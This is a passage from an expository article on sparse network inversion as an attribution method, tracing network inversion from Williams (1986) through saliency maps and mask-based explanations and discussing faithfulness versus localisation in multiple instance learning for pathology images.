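# Sparse network inversion as a method of input attribution

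## Attribution, bags of instances and the question the method answers

Sparse network inversion is a method for finding which parts of an input led a neural network to its output. It starts with a trained network and one input, such as a microscope image of tissue. It then changes the image in many small steps to make the network's output more certain, while a penalty pulls every pixel value towards zero. Parts of the image that support the output grow stronger, and the rest fade. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), at the Korean university POSTECH and at BARO AI, published the method in *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning*. They built it for networks that give one label to a whole group of items, to find which items were responsible for the label.

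### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. We write it as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and $\theta$ is the set of all the weights. The output might be the probability $p$ that an image shows cancer.

Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. For a yes-or-no label $y$ (1 for cancer, 0 for none) the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood:

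$$\ell = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the image does show cancer, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The training algorithm computes the derivative of this loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is an ordinary function of the input, $f(x)$.

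One can also differentiate that function with respect to the pixels. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and everything else, including the weights, stays the same. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, gives this derivative for all pixels in a single pass. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out that this is the same calculation used in training, except that the image varies instead of the weights.

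Their motivating case is a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$. Here the derivative for pixel $i$ is simply $w_i$, whatever the image, so a pixel with a large $w_i$ matters a great deal and a pixel with $w_i=0$ does not matter at all. Deep networks are far from linear. Close to a particular image $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates them:

$$f(x)\approx f(x_0)+\sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}(x_i-x_{0,i})$$

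A derivative reliably predicts how the output changes only when the input stays close to its original value. Suppose a network has one input and the output $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-(10x-5)})$, an S-shaped curve. At $x=1$ the output is 0.993, but the derivative is only 0.066 because the curve has flattened out. Extrapolating from the derivative predicts that the output would fall by 0.066 if the input dropped to 0, whereas it actually falls by 0.987. The input is responsible for nearly the whole output even though its gradient is near zero. This is called saturation, and it is one reason why a method might take many steps through the space of inputs, even though a single derivative takes much less computation.

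### Attribution

An attribution assigns each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as a vector with one entry per input feature that distributes the credit or blame for a single prediction. The features can be pixels, words or, in most of what follows, image patches.

The input gradient is one candidate for such a score. Many other methods compare the prediction with the output on a reference input, in which the features count as absent, and require the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs. The scores can then depend heavily on the reference, as an example from Sarpong and Commey shows. The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ has output 1 at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, averages the input gradient along the straight line from the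 reference to the input and multiplies each component by the change in that feature. If the reference is $(0,0)$, each feature gets $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$. If the reference is $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes, and the scores are 0 and 1.

Both answers are correct because they make different comparisons. A feature's contribution is not well defined until we specify what it would mean for the feature to be missing. The same problem occurs with real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

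### Bags and instances

Now suppose a hospital has a large archive of tissue images, and a program cuts each image into perhaps a few hundred patches. Each image has one label, "cancer" or "no cancer", but the archive doesn't record where the cancer is. An expert could mark the patches one by one, but this takes a great deal of time and money.

In machine learning terms, the image is a bag, each patch is an instance, and learning from labels for whole bags is called multiple instance learning. The idea dates from work on drug activity in the 1990s. A molecule can fold into several shapes, and chemists could measure whether the molecule worked but not which shape was responsible. Digital pathology has since become one of the main applications. *SCALE* (2026) describes one family of bag-level models, which average the patches with learned weights called attention scores, as widely used for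 predictions from whole microscope slides.

To connect the label of the bag with its contents one needs an assumption. The standard one is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Give each of the $K$ patches an unseen label $Y_k$, equal to 1 if the patch contains cancer and 0 otherwise. The label of the bag is then

$$Y=\mathrm{OR}(Y_1,\dots,Y_K)=\max_k Y_k$$

The number of patches can differ from image to image, and their order doesn't matter. The assumption that one positive patch makes the whole image positive is natural for cancer, since a single malignant patch is enough for the diagnosis. It is less natural elsewhere. For example, a photograph counts as a beach only if it has both sand and water.

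Because of the OR, a "no cancer" label is much more informative than a "cancer" label. "No cancer" means that every patch in the image must be 0, while "cancer" rules out only one of the $2^K$ possible ways to label the patches, the one with all zeros. That leaves 15 possibilities for an image with four patches and $2^{400}-1$ for one with 400.

Liu, Wu and Zhou (2012), in *Key Instance Detection in Multi-Instance Learning*, defined a task to address this gap. Key instance detection means finding the instances that make a bag positive when training supplied only bag labels. They wrote that the problem had been largely unexplored until then. Their method linked similar instances in a graph and had neighbours vote on one another, and it also predicted bag labels better than existing methods.

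A model can label bags well and still be poor at finding key instances. Suppose an image has forty cancerous patches, three of them obvious. A model that responds only to those three will label the image correctly, and because the loss depends only on the bag label, training does little to make the model detect the other thirty-seven. Shin and colleagues designed their method to address this failure. In their experience, a bag-level model's attention scores concentrate on a few easily distinguished key instances, and the model treats the less distinctive ones as negative.

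### Faithfulness and localisation accuracy

An attribution on a tissue image can be judged by two different criteria. Localisation accuracy is whether the high-scoring patches are those where an expert sees cancer, while faithfulness is whether they are those the model used. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

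It is easy to build a case in which the two come apart. Suppose that one hospital treats most of the cancer patients in the training data, and that its scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. A network trained on these images learns to detect the mark and nothing else. Give it an image of four patches, for which its output is 0.95, and blank out one patch at a time:

| Patch | Content | Output with the patch blanked out | Expert's label |
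|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour | 0.95 | Cancer |
| 2 | Scanner mark | 0.05 | No cancer |
| 3 | Healthy tissue | 0.95 | No cancer |
| 4 | Healthy tissue | 0.95 | No cancer |

A faithful attribution gives patch 2 a score of 0.90 and the other patches zero. It fails on localisation accuracy because none of the credit falls on the tumour. A procedure that ignores the network and highlights the patch with the most crowded cell nuclei would pick patch 1 and score perfectly, yet be entirely wrong about the model. A poor localisation score can therefore mean either a poor attribution or a good attribution of a poor model, and the expert's labels alone are not enough to tell which.

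The difference matters in practice for a clinician. Shanklin and colleagues describe a doctor who consults an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The crowded-nuclei procedure would reassure that doctor even if the network had never learned to recognise a tumour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

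The scanner mark is close to a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from the other two. They trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai images. It had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image.

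A network may be able to recognise the hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues ran a further experiment. They assembled training sets with equal numbers of patients from two hospital systems and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). When the two systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from a third. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other system, the score on new images from those two systems rose to 0.899, while the score on the third system's images fell to 0.641. The third system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but one would expect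 this pattern if the network had learned where an image came from and used that as a proxy for disease.

Tissue images can also contain shortcuts, and some are harder to isolate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows that in CAMELYON17, a public set of microscope images for detecting metastases, one hospital's images have a pink cast and another's tend towards purple. If the hospitals also differ in how many of their samples are cancerous, colour becomes a shortcut to the label. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found that large networks pretrained on pathology images still suffer from scanner bias. Even a faithful ranking of patches will not single out a colour cast, because the cast is in every patch, whereas a mark in the corner occupies only one.

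Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that localisation and faithfulness can change separately in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices, with and without an extra training term that makes the network's heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra term, the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the heatmap lying inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved slightly, one got slightly worse and the third stayed at 0.57. The study used a single random seed, and the two small changes are within the spread between its test folds, so the safest reading is that localisation improved without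 a detectable improvement in faithfulness.

Their figures for pituitary tumours are stranger, because both networks classified these tumours correctly more than 94% of the time with less than 6% of the heatmap inside the tumour. The heatmaps may be bad, or the networks may rely on something outside the tumour. The second explanation is quite possible, because earlier work had shown that one can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the rest of the picture.

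Faithfulness also has its own difficulties, one of which appears under the OR assumption. If an image has two cancerous patches and the model computes the OR perfectly, the output stays positive when either patch is the only one kept, and also when it is the only one removed. Each patch is therefore all the model needs by the first test, but makes no difference by the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures based on keeping and on removing can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

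Shin and colleagues describe the purpose of sparse network inversion in two ways. They use it to find which instances contributed to the trained model's prediction, which is a question of faithfulness, but they judge the result by how well it recovers the key instances according to expert or known labels, which is localisation accuracy. The two aims conflict when the model relies on a scanner mark, and they can conflict even when it relies only on tumour. If its output depends on three obvious tumour patches out of forty, a faithful attribution should return those three, while a perfect key instance detector should return all forty.

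## Network inversion from the 1980s to 2015: finding an input for a chosen output

Network inversion takes a trained network and a chosen output, holds the weights fixed, and searches for an input that produces that output. *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) gave the first method for doing this. Williams had just co-written a paper on training networks by backpropagation, and saw that the same calculation could be used for inversion. Given any two of the input, the weights and the output, one can solve for the third. Running the network computes the output, training finds the weights, and inversion finds an input.

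The test case was a small network that took three letters as input and output the speech sound of the middle one. Williams trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won), then fixed the weights and ran it backwards, from sounds to letters. This was difficult for "was" and "won" because they share a vowel sound but spell it differently. When Williams presented the sounds of "was" one at a time, the best spelling after the second sound was "wos". The last sound changed the "o" to an "a", but the "o" stayed when Williams presented the last sound of "won" instead.

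### The procedure

Let $t$ be the chosen output, with one entry $t_k$ for each output unit, and let $f_k(x)$ be what the network gives for the input $x$. The usual measure of error is the squared difference:

$$E(x)=\tfrac12\sum_k\big(f_k(x)-t_k\big)^2$$

Inversion lowers this error by changing $x$:

1. Fix the weights and choose the target $t$.
2. Choose a starting input. This can be random noise or the same value everywhere (Williams typically set the unknown letters to 0.1).
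3. Run the network forwards and compute the error at the output.
4. Backpropagate the error to the input, which gives the derivative of $E$ with respect to each input value.
5. Move every input value a small step against its derivative.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the output is close enough to the target.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to the update formula

$$x_i^{(n+1)}=x_i^{(n)}-\eta\sum_k\big(f_k(x^{(n)})-t_k\big)\left.\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x^{(n)}}$$

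where $\eta$ is the step size. Williams typically used $\eta=0.1$ and about 50 repetitions.

By the mid-1990s the procedure was a standard feature of neural network software. *The Algorithm* (1995), from the manual of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, describes a version that starts from a uniform input and stops when the output is within a preset distance of the target. In a sample run in *Inversion Display*, another page of the manual, the error fell only from 0.4997 to 0.4990 between cycles 50 and 250, then reached zero after 269 cycles. The likely cause of the delay is saturation, with one output unit stuck at the wrong extreme. The same page calls the algorithm "very unstable", since a slight change of settings could turn a run that converged into one that never ended.

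### What people used it for

Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets* and used it to examine what networks had learned. The inputs they found included counterexamples, which a network misclassifies. Linden (1992) explained in *Re: Network Inversion*, a message to an online discussion group, that these inputs lie very near the boundary between two classes. A person can label them correctly and add them to the training data, which moves the boundary.

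Hoskins, Hwang and Vagners (1992), in *Iterative inversion of neural networks and its application to adaptive control*, trained a network to predict how a machine responds to a command. To control the machine, they inverted the network while the machine was running to find a command that would give the desired response. When several inputs would produce the chosen output, which one the search finds may not matter much for control, but it matters a great deal for explaining a network.

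*Detection of Minimal Microfeatures by Internal Feedback* (Kindermann and Linden, 1989) is the early work closest to attribution. It combined the error signal at the input with "input decay", a steady pull on the input values, to find the parts of a pattern that "the network actually uses for discrimination" in networks that recognised letters. This is the basic idea of sparse network inversion, three decades before Shin and colleagues. Adding noise to the training data increased the number of such parts for a given pattern. The simulator manual describes a similar option that pulled the input towards a chosen value, and a value of 0 left more input units inactive.

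### One output, infinitely many inputs

Williams already described the problem as underdetermined, and Linden and Kindermann noted that the answer depends on the starting point. A unit with two inputs is enough to see why. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x_1+x_2-2)}}$$

and choose the target 0.88, which the unit gives when the expression in brackets equals 2. Every input with $2x_1+x_2=4$ satisfies this. These inputs form a straight line, and the output is the same all along it:

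| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Output | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0.88 | 4 | 16 |
| (1, 2) | 0.88 | 3 | 5 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 0.88 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, −2) | 0.88 | 5 | 13 |

Which of these inputs the plain procedure finds depends on the starting point. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is always a multiple of the weights $(2,1)$, so every step moves the input in that direction or directly back. The input's component along the line, in the direction $(1,-2)$, therefore keeps its starting value. Starting from $(0,0)$, the first step with $\eta=1$ leads to $(0.16,0.08)$, and the search ends at $(1.6,0.8)$. Starting from $(0,3)$, it ends at $(0.4,3.2)$.

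A penalty resolves the ambiguity by favoring some points over others. The L1 penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the inputs' absolute values. Suppose the search is at $(1,2)$. Lowering $x_2$ by 1 and raising $x_1$ by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged and reduces the sum by 0.5. Repeating this exchange reduces the sum further until $x_2$ reaches zero, so the L1 penalty selects $(2,0)$ from all the inputs on the line. A penalty on the sum of squares selects $(1.6,0.8)$ instead, with both inputs active. Methods designed to produce exact zeros therefore use the L1 penalty, which the 2020 algorithm handles with a proximal gradient method.

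The zero appears because one weight is larger than the other. If both weights were 1, every point between $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ would have the same L1 penalty, so the penalty could not single one out. The same problem can arise when two parts of an image carry equal evidence.

Adding the penalty to the error also makes the output miss its target slightly. With $\lambda=0.01$, the minimum of $E(x)+\lambda(|x_1|+|x_2|)$ is at about $(1.84,0)$, where the output is 0.84 instead of 0.88. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, objected to a formula of this type, which penalised the distance from a given input. They argued that no accurate solution exists unless that input already produces the chosen output. They preferred to make the output a strict requirement and then minimise something else, such as one input value or the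 distance from a reference point. The objection is correct, but a small error in the output matters less for attribution, where the aim is to learn which inputs stay nonzero.

Lu and colleagues could also use their method to explore the set of solutions deliberately. They trained a small network to distinguish three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. On 90 flowers held out of training, it correctly classified all the setosas and more than 93% of each of the other species. For each of its outputs on 30 setosas, they then found the inputs with the smallest and largest values of each measurement. All 240 resulting inputs had at least one measurement near zero, which is impossible for a real flower, yet the network classified every one as setosa. Testing on the held-out flowers had not revealed this because their measurements fell in the same range as those of the training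 flowers.

According to *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024), a 1990 paper by Kindermann and Linden showed that digit-recognition networks could classify new digits well but often failed to reject random patterns.

### Class images and saliency maps

Interest in the method revived when convolutional networks began to do well on large collections of photographs. Simonyan and colleagues trained one on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes and published two ways of examining it in a 2013 paper.

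One was a form of inversion, which built on earlier work on individual units. The network computes a score $S_c$ for each class $c$ and then converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image $I$ with a high score for a chosen class:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty on the sum of squares keeps the pixel values small. They started from an image of zeros and, at the end, added back the average training image, which they had subtracted for training. They maximised the score rather than the probability because the probability of a class such as "goose" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall. Maximising the probability gave less clear pictures.

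The other was gradient saliency. It takes an actual image $I_0$, computes the derivative of the class score for every pixel, and discards the sign. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the map takes the largest of the three:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I_0}\right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position, and $k$ gives its colour channel. The computation takes one backward pass and requires no search or choice of starting point.

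A class image represents a class in general, while a saliency map describes a single photograph. Saliency maps understate an input's contribution under saturation, but they can also overstate it. For the two-input unit above, the score is $2x_1+x_2-2$, so the saliency is $(2,1)$ everywhere. At $(2,0)$, the second input is zero and adds nothing to the score, but its saliency is still half that of the first.

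Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects. They suspected that a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the most salient pixels as a seed and let a colour-based method fill in the rest. In a public competition in which a system could name five classes and draw a box for each, the method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on data showing where the objects were, had an error of 29.9%. Their result is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, although it is partly due to the colour-based method. Shin and colleagues later made the same complaint about attention scores, that they pick out only the most distinctive parts.

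### Penalties that favour natural images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, moved the target from the class score to the layers inside the network. They passed a photograph $x_0$ through the network, recorded the values $\Phi_0=\Phi(x_0)$ at some layer, and threw the photograph away. Starting from random noise, they then looked for an image that reproduced those values. Leaving out a scaling constant, they minimised

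$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}+\lambda_\alpha\sum_i|x_i|^6+\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

The sixth power penalises extreme pixel values heavily and ordinary ones hardly at all, so it keeps the image within a normal range of brightness. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the image smooth. Both terms encode facts about photographs in general.

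The method recovered nearly the original photograph from the early layers, but a composition of similar parts from the last layers. For example, it turned a photograph of a flamingo into an image with several copies of the bird at different positions and sizes. Different random starts gave different images that were practically equivalent for the network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi then varied the smoothness penalty. At the last layer, the average error was 8.5% with a strong penalty and 5.3% with one a hundred times weaker. The weaker penalty gave images that matched the network's values more closely but barely resembled natural images. Much of the recognisable pictures' appearance therefore comes from the penalty, so some of what they show may not be evidence about the network.

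Another of their experiments comes close to attribution. They reconstructed an image from only the central 5 × 5 block of positions in a layer. The penalties suppressed the parts of the image that did not affect those units, and the remaining area was sometimes much smaller than the area the units were connected to.

### Why inversion without such penalties gives noise

Part of the explanation is that the network has far more inputs than outputs. The network that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted takes colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 input values, and its last layer has 1,000 outputs. Near any given image the network is approximately linear, and a linear function from 154,587 values to 1,000 has at least 153,587 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. The two-input unit had one such direction, and the search never altered the input along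 it. In a real network these directions shift as the image changes, so the search does not preserve the starting noise exactly. Still, if the search starts from noise, reducing the output error does little to make the image smooth.

The updates also add noise. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and darkening the others by the same amount raises the score by $150{,}000\times0.001\times0.01=1.5$, but nobody would notice the change. Gradient steps easily produce such patterns because they change all the pixels at once. Photographs almost never contain these patterns, so training on photographs does little to reduce the network's response to them. Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible noise can change a network's classification. Mahendran and Vedaldi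 similarly point out that this noise has a fine structure that is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

Researchers have tried many remedies. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) lists smoothness penalties, penalties learned from patches of real images, and separate networks trained to generate realistic pictures. An L1 penalty on the pixels is a weaker constraint than any of these. It limits how much of the image is active, but a few hundred scattered pixels can satisfy it as well as a compact object does.

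### Random-looking images with near-perfect scores

The problem persists in better networks. In *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues inverted five networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Three were simple networks with one, two and six layers, and two were vision transformers, a current type of image network, with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%.

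For the simple networks they worked backwards one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and applies an invertible curve. Undoing the curve gives a vector $z$, and the inputs that lead to it are

$$x=W^{+}(z-b)+Ns$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ (which gives the smallest suitable input), the columns of $N$ are the directions that $W$ maps to zero, and $s$ is any vector at all. For the two-input unit this is $(1.6,0.8)+s(1,-2)$, the line in the table. Pattichis and colleagues drew $s$ at random in each layer, then ran the finished image through the network to check it. For the transformers they started from random images and used a root-finding algorithm, with at most 30 steps.

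Every image Pattichis and colleagues present scores at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. The images for the one-layer network look somewhat like digits. Those for the deeper networks look like pure noise, and the images for the more accurate transformer look even more random than those for the less accurate one. Pattichis and colleagues conclude that randomness increases with the complexity of the network, but they judged this by eye, on five networks. They also introduced randomness themselves, through the starting images and $s$. Their results prove that noise-like inputs with these scores exist and are easy to find, but not that every search will end at one. An earlier method by two of the same researchers started from training images and produced results close to the training set.

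Suhail, Tang and Sethi reached a similar result by training a second network to generate the inputs. A classifier confidently placed the generated images in the chosen class, although they were unlike anything in the training data. In *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) suggest steering the search back towards images that resemble the training data by requiring the generated image to keep its class under small changes. Such changes tend to alter the class of a random image more easily than that of a training example.

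### What an optimised input can explain

Inversion shows what would be enough to produce an output, but the network may have relied on something else in a particular image. Suppose the two-input unit receives the actual input $(1,2)$ and gives 0.88. Both inputs contribute equally, since $2\times1$ and $1\times2$ are both 2, and setting either one to zero lowers the output to 0.5. Inversion with an L1 penalty nevertheless selects $(2,0)$, which as an attribution would give all the credit to the first input. That input could have produced the output alone if its value had been 2, but its value was 1.

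Starting the search from the actual input does not solve the problem. The penalty lowers both values at the same rate, while the output error raises the first twice as strongly as the second, so with enough steps the search moves along the line from $(1,2)$ towards $(2,0)$. This happens because the search can raise an input above its actual value. If it could only keep or delete each input, as in the mask methods that appeared from 2017, it would have to keep both to preserve the output of 0.88.

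## Inversion turned into attribution, 2017 to 2019

Plain inversion searches all possible inputs for one that gives a chosen output. Between 2017 and 2019, four groups of researchers restricted the search to versions of an actual input with parts removed, and looked for the smallest part that would preserve the network's output. The result is an attribution because everything in it was already in the input.

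To take away part of an input, one needs something to put in its place. Let $x$ be the input, $b$ the baseline value for each feature, and $m$ a mask with an entry between 0 and 1 for each feature. The altered input is

$$\tilde x=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot b$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A feature with $m_i=1$ keeps its value, and one with $m_i=0$ takes the baseline value.

Consider again the two-input unit from the previous section, which gives 0.88 for the input $(1,2)$. With a baseline of zero, the altered input is $(m_1,2m_2)$ and the output is

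$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2m_1+2m_2-2)}}$$

Keeping the output at 0.88 requires both inputs in full. Either input alone is enough to keep it at 0.5 or above, so at that threshold each is a sufficient subset, meaning a part of the input that preserves the prediction when kept alone. An input can have several sufficient subsets, and these depend on how closely we want to preserve the output.

### A mask that blurs the image

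In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) started from the problem that a linear model's gradient saliency is the same for every image. Differentiating with respect to a mask on the input instead scores each feature by its weight times its value. For the two-input unit at $(2,0)$, this changes the scores from $(2,1)$ to $(4,0)$, so the input that is zero correctly gets a score of zero.

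They then went from a single derivative to an optimisation over the whole mask. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to delete as little as possible while making the probability $f_c$ of the class $c$ collapse:

$$\min_{m}\;\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\tilde x)$$

The L1 penalty here measures how much of the image the mask deletes. The preservation game does the reverse and minimises $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(\tilde x)$ to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the probability high. For the baseline they considered an average colour, random noise and a heavily blurred copy of the image, and mostly used the blur. With blur, an intermediate mask value gives a weaker blur at that pixel rather than a mixture of two images.

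The two games can produce very different results. For the image with two cancerous patches and a perfect OR, the preservation game returns just one patch, while the deletion game has to remove both. With forty such patches, preservation would still return one, while deletion would have to remove all forty. Deletion therefore suits key instance detection better, provided that the model responds to all the patches.

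### Artefacts

The simple objective failed in practice. Fong and Vedaldi found that the optimisation strongly tended to produce masks that disrupt the network's output without hiding the object. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky around a pole but left the pole unchanged. Both masks satisfied the objective because they stopped the network from recognising the image.

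A mask with a free value for every pixel can form patterns that did not appear in the network's training data, even though it can only remove content from the image. The same problem fills plain inversions with noise. Such patterns are easier to produce when the mask replaces pixels with an average colour or random noise, which create sharp contrasts, than when it blurs them.

Fong and Vedaldi added three safeguards. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, which leaves 784 variables instead of 50,176. They penalised differences between neighbouring mask values, and they averaged the result over small random shifts of the image, so that a mask could not depend on exact alignment. The full objective is

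$$\min_{m}\;\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\big[f_c(\tilde x_\tau)\big]$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask around position $u$, and $\tilde x_\tau$ is the altered image after a shift $\tau$ of up to three pixels. They used $\lambda_1=10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2=10^{-2}$ and $\beta=3$, and ran Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 300 steps. The safeguards had a price. The method did poorly on very small objects, and Fong and Vedaldi blamed the two penalties.

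The masks found small regions that mattered to the network. Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around the most salient part of each map, blurred the contents and measured the fall in the class probability. To suppress that probability by 80% to 99%, their method needed smaller boxes on average than any method they compared it with. The method optimises something close to this measure, so one would expect it to do well.

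For one image of the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The training images for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars. For a picture of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

Localisation accuracy hardly improved. When Fong and Vedaldi turned the maps into boxes around objects in about 50,000 photographs, the error was between 43.1% and 44.0%, depending on how they set the threshold. Gradient saliency had errors between 41.7% and 46.0%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on this test, because a minimal mask may cover only a dog's face.

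### Guided feature inversion

*Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2018) builds directly on Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of images from inner layers. Reconstructions from late layers keep the rough shape and position of objects but lose much of the rest, which suggests that they could show what the network has kept. Du and colleagues rejected the obvious way to get an attribution, subtracting the reconstruction from the original pixel by pixel, because neighbouring pixels with similar colours could get very different scores.

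They instead required the reconstruction to be a weighted mixture of the original image and a background, so that the weights themselves are the explanation. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the values at the chosen layer, the first version of the objective is

$$\min_{m}\;\lVert\Phi(\tilde x)-\Phi(x)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}m_i$$

where $d$ is the number of mask values. A mask of all ones gives no error, and the second term makes the mask as small as the error allows. They considered the same kinds of background as Fong and Vedaldi and used a blurred copy in the experiments. For $\Phi$ they chose the last pooling layer, since the layers after it discard information about position.

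This kind of mask keeps every prominent object, regardless of the chosen class. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it kept both animals. Du and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which raises the probability of the chosen class in the part of the image that the mask keeps and lowers it in the rest. This combines the preservation game with the deletion game.

To prevent artefacts, they restricted the mask more severely than Fong and Vedaldi had. A late layer of VGG-19, the network they used, produces 512 coarse maps of 14 × 14 values, many of which respond to recognisable things such as faces. The mask had to be a weighted sum of these maps, stretched to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the image. They therefore optimised only the 512 weights $\omega_i$, which could not be negative, and replaced the penalty on the mask's area with an L1 penalty on the weights.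 They ran Adam for 10 steps in the first stage and 70 in the second, resetting negative weights to zero after each step. Each image took about eight seconds.

The L1 penalty puts no real limit on the size of the mask. Dividing all the weights by ten makes the penalty ten times smaller but, because of the stretching, leaves the mask unchanged. The penalty pushes weights down and the reset stops them at zero, so some may still reach exactly zero, but whether they do depends on the path the optimiser takes. Even a mask built from few maps can cover many pixels.

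On the same localisation task, Du and colleagues reported an error of 38.2%, against 43.2% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. The second figure comes from Fong and Vedaldi's paper, which mostly used a different network, GoogLeNet, so the change of network may explain part of the gap. The choice of layer for the maps affected the error more than the choice of method. The error rose to 43.7% with the next layer up, and to 49.2% and 54.0% with two earlier layers. In a test of whether the highest point of the map fell on an object of the right class, their method scored 54.7%, compared with 48.3% for always picking the centre of the image. Grad-CAM, which combines such maps using a fixed formula instead of a search, scored 55.0%.

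These results all measure localisation accuracy. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, because maps that respond to objects will tend to put the mask on an object even if the network's decision depends on something else. In the picture of the elephant and the zebra, the method located the zebra for the class "zebra", although the network gave that class a probability of 0.2%.

### The least that keeps the class

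The closest forerunner of sparse network inversion was *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research and the University of Michigan. Following a practice in medicine, it divided an explanation into pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. The symptoms the patient has are the pertinent positives, which are minimally sufficient for the diagnosis. The missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives, which would change the diagnosis if they appeared.

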